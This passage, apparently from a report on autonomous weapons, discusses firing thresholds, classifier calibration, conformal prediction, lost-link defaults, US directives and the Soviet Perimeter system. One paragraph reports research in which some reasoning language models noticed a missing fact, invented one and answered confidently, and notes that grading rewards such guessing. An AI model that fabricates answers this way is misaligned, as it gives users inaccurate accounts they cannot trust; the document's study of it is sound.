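In the formula, Haque would set *C* above *M* even when equal numbers of lives are at stake. Schmitt and Schauss prefer to balance military value against the risk to civilians without that moral weighting. The disagreement matters less for an unmanned weapon hunting tanks far from friendly troops, because sparing a doubtful target puts nobody in immediate danger. Both approaches would then require a high threshold for firing unless the target was exceptionally valuable.

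### Whether lives and military advantage fit on one scale

The formula compares the death of a civilian with the escape of a tank, and many people doubt that the two can be meaningfully compared. Some delegates at the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I in the 1970s objected to the proportionality rule because it compared "incommensurate values", and feared that attackers could always claim enough military advantage to justify an attack. Schmitt and Schauss call these concerns fair. Putting a number on the comparison might make an arbitrary judgement look scientific.

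The reply is that any weapon with a fixed threshold already makes the comparison. Turning the formula around gives the ratio that a threshold implies:

*C* / *M* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A weapon that fires when the probability that an object is a target exceeds 95% acts as if one wrongful strike were as bad as 19 missed targets, even if its designers never discussed this. At a 90% threshold, the number is nine. An invented case in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) shows how a specification can hide such a choice. It allows an autonomous weapon to be used only if its classifier is at least 88% accurate overall. Overall accuracy counts mistaking a civilian for a target and mistaking a target for a civilian as equal errors. If nine out of ten objects are civilian, a classifier that labels everything civilian is 90% accurate and passes. A classifier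 that recognises every target but wrongly flags 13% of the civilians also passes.

Designers can't avoid a trade-off, but one number may not express it correctly. A fixed threshold doesn't reflect changes in a target's value during a battle, which a human commander could take into account. People may also reject some trades outright. Designers can build such limits in as separate rules, for example by banning the weapon from areas around schools however high its confidence. The weapon still needs a threshold for the places where it may fire. Stating the ratio implied by that threshold lets a commander or lawyer ask whether they want to give up 19 real targets to avoid one wrongful strike, and refuse to approve the weapon if they don't.

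## Measuring whether a system knows when it does not know

A 99% threshold for firing protects civilians only if about 99 of every 100 objects that score 99% are targets. The way a classifier produces its scores does not ensure this. Reviewers have to check the scores against cases whose answers they know, then judge whether the findings will still hold where the system will be used.

### Calibration

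A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, gives the example of a detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To check calibration, testers group past predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. The table shows invented results for a classifier tested on 1,000 vehicles photographed in clear weather and again in fog. For simplicity, the classifier states the same confidence both times.

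| Average stated confidence | Vehicles | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 62% | 35% |
| 80% | 300 | 79% | 50% |
| 95% | 500 | 94% | 70% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy and weights each group by its size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

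For the invented classifier this comes to 1.2 percentage points in clear weather and 26.5 in fog.

A system can have a low average calibration error and still be overconfident in the cases where it would attack. If a weapon attacks only at scores of 99% or higher, and 2% of all cases score 99% but only 80% of those are right, that group adds just 0.4 percentage points to the calibration error, although one strike in five would be wrong. A reviewer therefore needs to know the system's accuracy in the cases that would trigger an attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calibrated system can also be useless. Where one vehicle in ten is a target, a program that assigns every vehicle a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish targets from other vehicles.

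The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit examples held back from training. In the earlier example of forced classification, dividing by two would lower the combine harvester's "tank" score from 94% to 74%. The label would still be "tank", because the method changes only the confidence.

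### What cloud and noise do to confidence

Lehmann and colleagues measured how well calibration holds up as image quality drops. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image networks, using clean satellite and aerial images, and tested the classifiers on four datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy.

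| Disturbance | Clean images | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

At grade 5 the simulated cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is expected. The danger is that confidence fell less than accuracy did. The calibration error rose from about 4 points on clean images to between 32 and 82 points under the heaviest cloud, depending on the network. Temperature scaling did not help because the researchers fitted it on clean images, as an engineer would have to do before deployment. For the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the error under grade 3 cloud was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after.

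The networks' calibration ranking on clean images also barely predicted their ranking under cloud, so a buyer who picked the best-calibrated model from a clear-weather test would have done little better than choosing at random. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

These disturbances were artificial, and the researchers did not retrain the underlying networks, which might have changed the result. Not every model fails this way. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, found that the widely used YOLO family kept a low calibration error in bad weather. Elsewhere in the comparison, the error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Successful recalibration makes a detector's confidence match its accuracy but does not improve that accuracy.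 *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence estimates in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks put the probability that a vehicle is a tank at 97%, 95%, 60%, 35% and 20%. The average is 61%, well below any sensible firing threshold, whereas a system that used only the first network would have reported 97%. The spread is a sign that the training data were not enough to determine what this vehicle is.

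Comparing the answers of several models does not reveal an error that they all make. Five networks trained on the same photographs may all have learned that a long tube on a vehicle means a gun, in which case they would all mistake a crane lorry for an armed vehicle. Because they learned from the same photographs, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, ensembles of five classifiers reduced the calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud but left most of it. For one network, the ensemble lowered the error by 2.6 points at grade 3 and raised it by 2.7 points at grade 5. This was a weak form of ensemble because all five classifiers shared the same underlying network and differed only in the last layer. Disagreement among five fully separate networks might be more useful, but running them would take about five times as much computation,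 which matters on a small drone.

The researchers also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a range of possible classifiers instead of one. It roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled the error on clean images. A designer who expects bad conditions might accept that trade-off.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach measures how far an input lies from anything in the training data. A classifier converts each image into a long list of numbers before it assigns a label, and similar images usually produce similar lists. One common detector stores the lists for a reference set of images. For a new image, it measures the distance from that image's list to the nearest stored list, or to the tenth or hundredth nearest. The detector flags the image as out-of-distribution if this distance exceeds a limit set so that 99% of the reference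 images fall within it.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this detector at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real images.

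The detector flagged every one of 7,200 photographs of household objects and every image of pure noise. It did much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on real vehicles. The best of the four networks that the researchers examined closely classified 1,173 of 1,345 real images correctly:

| Result for the best network | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 336 | 96 |
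| Not flagged | 837 | 76 |

Holding back on every flagged image would have prevented 96 of the 172 errors but also given up 336 correct identifications. The detector would have passed the other 76 errors as familiar. With another network, the detector flagged 92% of a set of simulated images, yet the network classified the flagged images more accurately than the rest. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is not a good proxy for accuracy. A flag can be a reason for a weapon to hold fire, but the lack of a flag is not evidence that the label is right.

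The test used one detection method and one type of network, and better detectors may exist. But a more basic difficulty is that an image may look unfamiliar in ways that do not matter, such as having less background noise, and familiar in ways that mislead the classifier.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) found that much of a network's apparent skill at recognising vehicles in radar images came from the ground around them. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, bare soil and sandstone, from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. It recognised 96.8% of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8% in a factory area, a town and woodland, where random guessing would give 2.5%. When Shaya blanked out the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. When Shaya blanked out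 the vehicles instead, a network still named the right vehicle in 75.6% of images of the old scenes and 6.9% of images of the new ones.

Another of Shaya's experiments simulated a common weakness of military reference libraries, which hold images of some vehicles from every angle and others from only a few. The network was trained on 30 vehicle types from the angle used in the test and 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised 9.0% of the test images of those 10 types and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. When none of the 40 types had training images from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%, so the vehicles missing that angle were recognised less often when the library included it for other types than when it included it for none. Shaya calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores, so the experiment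 demonstrates misidentification but not overconfidence.

Shaya's remedy checks the viewing angle instead of relying on the network's own judgement. The angle from which an image was taken is usually available, so the system can compare it with the nearest library entry for each possible vehicle and pass the case to an analyst if the difference is large. Without a link to an analyst, the system would have to hold off. This works because angle is a known source of error. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that users who cannot see how an identification system reaches its answers may not know what would make it fail, and so cannot set limits to guard against it. The network's dependence on background would have been one such unknown source of error if nobody had tested it with the vehicles removed.

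### Abstaining from doubtful cases

A classifier that can abstain gives a label only when its confidence exceeds a set level. Raising that level should reduce errors, but the system then labels fewer cases. The calibration table, which covers 1,000 vehicles, shows this tradeoff and how fog affects it.

| Rule | Share answered | Errors among answers, clear weather | Errors among answers, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
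| Answer everything | 100% | 17% | 43% |
| Answer at 80% confidence or more | 80% | 12% | 38% |
| Answer only at 95% | 50% | 6% | 30% |

A reviewer needs to know both the error rate and the share of cases the system answers, for each condition in which it will operate. If a specification states only the error rate, a system can meet it by almost never answering, and if it states only the share answered, a system can meet it by guessing.

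Abstention works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, even if the confidence scores are not exactly calibrated. This ordering holds in the invented fog example, but it weakened in the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues. On clean images, dropping the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. As the cloud or noise grew heavier, the benefit shrank to zero, and for some of the most overconfident networks, dropping those cases slightly reduced accuracy. At that point, a right answer was at least as likely to be discarded as a wrong one. A weapon in that state would appear cautious because it held fire on some objects, but it would be no safer when it did fire.

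### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and a mathematical guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. It can be added to any trained classifier. For example, testers with 500 labelled images that the classifier did not see in training could require that the set miss the right label no more than 5% of the time.

1. For each image, they calculate an error score, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
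2. They sort the 500 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They find the position of the cut-off by multiplying 501 by 0.95, which gives 475.95, and rounding up. The cut-off is the 476th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the 476th score is 0.90, the set contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 10%. An object rated 85% tank, 12% bus and 3% truck gets the set "tank or bus". The weapon would hold fire under a cautious rule that permits an attack only when "tank" is the only label in the set.

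The proof uses ranks, as Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada explain in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026). If the new image comes from the same source as the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501 among all the scores. The chance that it ranks within the first 476 is 476/501, or 95.01%. Ties between scores can only raise this chance. The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the 501 images are equally probable in any order. It holds however good or bad the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

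What the theorem guarantees is an average over all the sets of 500 images that the testers might have drawn and all the new images that might follow. With one particular set of 500, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93% and 97%. The guarantee also leaves out several things that matter for a weapon:

- It does not hold for each class. If 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are buses, the sets could omit "bus" for all 50 and still be right 95% of the time.
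- It does not hold for the cases on which the weapon acts. If only a fifth of images produce a single label and all the errors fall among them, a quarter of those single labels are wrong.
- It does not cover objects outside the list. The combine harvester would get the set "tank", because the right answer was never available.

Testers can address the first weakness by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, if they have enough labelled examples of buses. The guarantee then also holds when buses become more common, as long as they look the same as before.

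### When new cases do not resemble the old ones

An enemy who adapts breaks the condition of exchangeability. The 500 calibration images are a fixed sample of how vehicles looked before the system went into service. An enemy who sees which vehicles get attacked will change how vehicles look and where they stand, so the new cases are no longer random draws from the old source. In the extreme, the enemy presents only the kind of case that fell in the missed 5%, and coverage drops to zero even though every calculation was correct. The guarantee can also fail without an enemy, for example when a hundred frames of one vehicle are treated as a hundred separate draws.

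Chenni and colleagues measured the effect of a change in conditions with no opponent involved. Their network estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. They set its cut-off on computer-generated images, aiming for sets of estimates that contained the truth 90% of the time (90% coverage). On real photographs of a model in a laboratory, coverage was 80.4% under soft light and 66.0% under a harsh lamp. Sometimes the method produced an empty set, which at least warns the user. But for 8.0% of the photographs under soft light and 18.1% under the harsh lamp, it produced a normal-looking set that did not contain the truth.

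When the researchers aimed for 95% coverage instead, actual coverage on the real photographs was over 96% under both kinds of light. When they aimed for 70%, it was 10.4% under one and 1.5% under the other. A reviewer who tested only the 95% setting would have missed this shortfall.

Armed forces are likely to meet the same problem. In *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer for UNIDIR, Deng (2023) reports that they lack high-quality labelled real-world data and are turning to artificial data. Chenni and colleagues partly solved the problem by using software to make the generated images look like the real photographs, keeping the known labels and recalculating the cut-off. At the 90% target, coverage rose to between 92% and 94%, and the misleading sets fell to about 3%. The answers also became much vaguer. In sample images, the typical radius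 of the region in which the method placed each point of the spacecraft grew from about 11 pixels to around 100. The method also needed unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, which would not be available for a disguise the enemy had not yet used.

The loss of coverage has a mathematical limit. If *d* is the total variation distance between the old and new error scores (0 if they follow the same distribution, 1 if they do not overlap), coverage is at least

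95% − *d*

With a *d* of 0.2, the guarantee falls to 75%. But calculating *d* requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and testers who have those could recalibrate instead. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), 1,000 labelled images from the new source were enough to restore the coverage. Other variants tolerate a new mixture of familiar conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested three new methods on mixtures of 26 known domains, and all three kept their coverage where the standard method sometimes failed. A method designed for the worst case also kept its coverage, but overshot the target by a wide margin. The three new methods would help if a drone flew over more desert and less forest than planners expected, but not if it flew over snow and the calibration data included none.

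### Language models and missing facts

Language models now help analysts combine reports and, as software agents, carry out multi-step tasks. They too can invent a value when one is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but is not told the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting necessary facts from solvable problems.

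Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate on solvable problems but reduced abstention by 24% on average compared with the original models. Some reasoning models noted in their working that a fact was missing, then made one up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when they failed to abstain. An instruction describing when not to answer helped models abstain, with or without the extra reasoning training. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe a tendency and not the current state of the art. The scoring was also imperfect, because another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human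 reviewers 88% of the time.

A likely cause is the way developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates this with two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions.

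| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the other model scores −4. Developers who reward only accuracy set this penalty to zero. The penalty works like the weight given to a wrongful strike in the firing rule of the last section. If it is 99 points, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 99% sure.

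Guessing was still common in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, launched a test with questions on 42 topics (*AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). All but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. By that measure, the two OpenAI models in the table guessed 33% and 99% of the time, though on different questions. They were almost equally accurate, so a model doesn't have to guess often to be capable. But a low rate doesn't show that a model is capable. On the version of the test in use before October 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Even the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67% of the questions correctly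 and had to guess or abstain on the rest.

None of these rates can serve as an error rate for a weapon. The tests use text questions with checkable answers, and leaving a question unanswered puts nobody in danger. A weapon's classifier works on images or radar echoes, usually with a different kind of network, and its developers may have trained it to handle doubt differently. The tests are more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence or propose targets, but they measure whether a model detects that a fact is missing, not that a fact is false. A model asked about the school in Minab would have found a complete entry that listed the site as military. Unless the entry included its date, the model would have had no reason to abstain.

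## Choosing what the system does when contact is lost

A drone that loses its link to its operators keeps flying and using fuel, and its weapons stay usable unless someone has arranged otherwise. Designers therefore program a default action into the drone before launch. They have to choose this action without knowing where the drone will be when the link fails, or whether a hill, a broken antenna or a jammer will cause the failure.

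### Six default actions

| Default action | In its favour | Risk | Suitable missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | An outage does not stop the mission. | Nobody can correct old orders or data. | Attacks on fixed targets that an operator has already chosen; unarmed mapping |
| Loiter | Many outages are short, and the operator can then take over again. | The drone uses fuel and is exposed, and its information ages. | Short outages in airspace without strong defences |
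| Return | People recover the drone and can inspect it. | It needs a reliable position, a clear route and friendly forces who recognise it. | Reusable aircraft and boats |
| Abort the attack | The weapon does not strike a target that nobody can confirm. | A real target escapes, and a missile already in flight must still come down somewhere. | Any attack on a target that may have moved or changed its use |
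| Deactivate | The weapon cannot attack anyone later. | Explosives remain on the ground or seabed, and a disabled defence protects nobody. | Mines, torpedoes and unattended ground weapons |
| Self-destruct | No live munition or secret equipment remains. | The blast or debris can hurt people, and a fault can trigger it early. | Cheap munitions over open ground or water |

Most designs combine several of these actions, such as loitering for a few minutes and then returning. Movement and weapons need separate defaults, because a drone can safely fly home on its own only if its weapons are locked.

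The designer must also decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. Suppose the ground station sends a message every second and 5% are lost at random. A drone that reacts to three missing messages in a row will have a false alarm roughly every two hours. If it waits for ten, false alarms will almost never happen, but at 40 m/s it flies 400 m in the meantime. Using two timers avoids most of this trade-off. The weapons can lock after three seconds, since the operator can easily unlock them after a false alarm. The drone turns for home only after several minutes.

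### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, restricted what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could do when communications degraded or failed. They were not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, a drone could finish its attack on the tank its pilot had marked, but it could not search for another.

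The 2023 revision leaves that sentence out. It also changes the limits on each engagement:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot stay within the limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
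| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The omission drew little notice. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the old text, did not mention it when he annotated the new one for a Washington think tank in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Human Rights Watch (2023) also did not mention it in a critical comparison of the two versions, though both noticed that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure".

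The omission changes less in practice than it seems to. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval under the 2023 text. It already needed that approval in 2012, because a design without the safeguard fell outside the ordinary approval route. But the old sentence gave engineers and testers a specific behaviour to build and check. The 2023 test is whether designers intend the weapon to work autonomously, and a badly built drone might pick a new target after losing its link even though nobody intended it to. Such a drone would still breach the general duty to minimise failures, since the Department of Defense lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure.

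The newer text is stricter about limits. Scharre reads it as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The change from "seek" to "obtain" also matters when the link is dead, because a jammed weapon can send a request but cannot obtain an answer, so termination is the only permitted course. But this rule applies only when the weapon can't finish within its limits. An approved autonomous weapon that loses contact inside its area, with time remaining, may keep attacking.

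Another 2023 change makes lost links more important. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they protected bases or vehicles with people present. Scharre notes that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The exemption now also covers networked weapons away from the base they defend, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. If the network fails, nobody may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

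The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would restore the lost-communications rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It would forbid a disconnected weapon to engage individual targets, groups or "general classes" that an operator has not previously selected, but this wording is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the weapon could attack only individual targets or groups that somebody had picked out. On a looser reading, selecting "enemy tanks" before launch would be enough, so the rule would make very little difference.

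In June 2026, a presidential memorandum also ordered an update to the directive, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

### Older rules for mines and torpedoes

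States agreed on default actions for weapons without operators long before computers existed. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, some of which broke loose and kept sinking Chinese fishing boats and merchant ships after the war ended. The Hague Convention on submarine contact mines followed in 1907. Under Article 1, a drifting mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo as soon as it misses its target.

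Each of these defaults takes effect after an event that a simple mechanism can detect, such as a slack cable or the end of a torpedo's run, so the weapon doesn't need to recognise a ship. The convention's weakness was its timetable, because states that lacked such mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Drifting mines are still a problem. In spring 2022 Turkish and Romanian divers disposed of some in the Black Sea, and that September another damaged a Romanian minesweeper.

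The 1996 protocol on landmines, part of the same treaty framework under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, turned the idea into numerical limits. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with no more than 10% failing to do so. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 0.1% of all the mines still work after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup must therefore disable 99% of those.

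The usual backup for a mine that fails to destroy itself is a battery that runs flat. This needs no signal, sensor or software, so most faults that stop the mine from destroying itself don't affect the backup. Likewise, if an autonomous weapon's main default depends on a computer detecting a lost link, its backup should work even when that computer has crashed.

These rates are design requirements, and field results can differ from what a manufacturer expects. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait found nearly 2,000 that had not destroyed themselves. That may still be within the protocol's 10%, and many of the mines may have had flat batteries, but people had to search the desert to find out. For mines that target vehicles, the protocol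 requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

### Permission that expires

The mine rules require a weapon to switch off after a set time. An autonomous weapon can carry a more detailed permission that specifies a target class, an area, a start and end time, and perhaps a maximum number of attacks. The software checks all of these before each attack. When the permission runs out, the weapon locks, and only a new order from an authorised person can unlock it. The lock works without receiving a message, so it suits a weapon that may be out of contact.

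CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the early 1980s that shows why time and area have to be considered together. If the missile found no ship where its crew had sent it, it searched the whole area the target could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large. If there is one merchant ship for every 200 square nautical miles, the missile might meet three or four of them in the smaller area and 14 in the larger one. As the area grows, real targets make up a smaller share of the ships in it. The Navy never fired this version in combat and later retired it.

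The other weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition designed to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially when the weapon searched larger areas or for longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

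A long permission can be reasonable where conditions change little. The CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

An expiring permission is only as reliable as the weapon's clock and position estimate. The weapon should measure elapsed time itself, since an outside time signal may be missing or false. It should also shrink its permitted area as its position becomes less certain. If the error might be 800 m, the weapon has to treat anything within 800 m of the boundary as outside. If it has no position estimate, it should act as though it is outside the area, and if it has no time measurement, it should treat the permission as expired.

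### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Writing limits into a permission does not help if a fault in the targeting software can bypass them. Runtime assurance puts the limits in a separate, much simpler program. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. A complex controller, which may include a neural network, generates each proposed action. A monitor checks the action against a short list of conditions. If the action would violate one, a switch gives control to a simple backup routine that flies a fixed pattern with the weapons locked. Engineers can often prove that a small monitor and backup will always work correctly, which they cannot do for the neural network.

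The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone flies at 40 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area. It covers 20 m in the half-second the switch takes, and a turn at a 30-degree bank carries it another 280 m forward. If its position may be wrong by 200 m, the monitor must start the switch 500 m before the edge. If jamming raises the possible error to 600 m, the monitor must start the switch 900 m before the edge.

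The US Air Force has used a related design on its F-16 fighters since 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an automatic system takes over from the pilot, pulls up and hands back control. The Air Force says the system has saved more than ten pilots.

Flying into the ground, leaving a set area and exceeding a time limit are easy to define and predict. The rule "do not attack a school bus" is harder to enforce because the monitor would need to recognise buses, using the same cameras and probably the same kind of classifier as the controller it is meant to check. Runtime assurance can therefore enforce a rule such as "no attack after 10:30", but it cannot establish that an attack at 10:15 has the right target. It also fails if the monitor and the controller rely on the same incorrect position data.

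### One mission, minute by minute

In this invented example, an armed drone is watching a radar vehicle that its operator selected two minutes ago. The drone's permission covers only that vehicle and expires at 10:30. The base is 15 minutes' flight away.

| Time | Event | Stored instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The last message arrives. | Track the selected vehicle. |
| 10:00:03 | Three messages are missing. | Lock the weapons against every other vehicle. |
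| 10:00:40 | The vehicle drives behind a warehouse. | Predict its position for at most 24 seconds. |
| 10:01:04 | The prediction expires. | Cancel the permission and lock all weapons. |
| 10:01:30 | A vehicle comes out. The classifier gives it 96%. | Record it and hold. |
| 10:02:00 | The link has been down for two minutes. | Loiter over open ground and try the backup radio. |
| 10:10:00 | The link has been down for ten minutes. | Fly home along a stored route. |
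| 10:14:00 | Satellite position and motion sensors disagree by 900 m. | Assume the larger error and keep further from towns. |
| 10:17:00 | The link returns for 20 seconds. | Send status and recordings. Keep the weapons locked. |
| 10:25:00 | The drone reaches the base. | Land with the weapons locked. |

The 24 seconds come from the earlier tracking example, in which the truck's position error reached 50 m after that time. Designers would disagree most about what the drone should do at 10:01:30. The vehicle is probably the one the operator chose, and if it is, holding lets an enemy radar survive. But the classifier is 96% confident that the vehicle is a radar of that type, not that it is the same vehicle. The track linking it to the operator's decision broke half a minute earlier, so to attack now, the drone would have to select a target itself, which the 2012 rule forbade.

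The brief contact at 10:17 presents a different danger, because software that resumed its last order would act on a selection made 19 minutes earlier. When the link returns, the system should therefore resume only communication and wait for the operator to make a new target selection.

### Drones that flew on

Default actions are software too, and they can fail when needed. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter on a test flight from Maryland. It should have returned to its base, but it flew about 23 miles (37 km) the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators then regained control from another ground station and landed it. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from starting its return procedure.

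In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. When the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, an American fighter shot it down over a remote area. In January 2017, the US Army lost contact with a Shadow reconnaissance drone near its base in southern Arizona. Soldiers searched for it there, but it turned up more than a week later in a tree in Colorado, over 600 miles (about 1,000 km) away.

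None of the three attacked anything, and three cases are too few to show how often lost-link procedures fail. They do show that an order to return is not enough by itself. The Reaper kept flying until an outside force ended its flight, and the Shadow apparently flew until its fuel ran low. A backup that ended the flight after a set time, over ground chosen for the purpose, would have addressed both cases, provided it did not depend on the equipment that had already failed.

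### Perimeter, where silence counts as evidence

The defaults discussed so far make a system do less when contact fails. The Soviet nuclear command system Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, did the opposite. It was built to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership, and it treated lost contact with the high command as one sign that this had happened.

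The best accounts come from Bruce Blair, an American analyst who described the system publicly in 1993, Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, and the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Their accounts broadly agree on the steps. In a crisis, the high command first had to switch the system on. A network of sensors measured light, radiation and ground shock to detect nuclear explosions. If the sensors registered explosions and the links to the General Staff had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

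This evidence does not support the popular picture of a machine that would launch by itself. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it, but historians cannot check his account against a complete official record. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but claims about its current sensors or use of artificial intelligence are rumour.

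Silence alone would be a terrible trigger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a given day of a crisis the chance that an attack has destroyed the high command is 1 in 100,000, and that faults cut the links on one day in 1,000. If the links go silent, the chance that the command is gone is still only about 1%. If explosion sensors also sound an alarm, and they give false alarms on one day in 10,000, independently of the links, the chance rises to about 99%. But an earthquake could break the cables and set off the seismic sensors at once, which would make the 99% figure far too high. Requiring advance activation and a human crew guards against some of these coincidences.

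Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made war less likely because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning like the one Petrov received in 1983. The argument is serious, but it rests on what leaders would have felt in a crisis that never came. It also does not apply to a drone, because Perimeter's designers feared losing the whole chain of command at once. When a drone loses contact, usually only the radio link has failed, and its commanders are alive and able to send another weapon.

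### Jamming as an off switch

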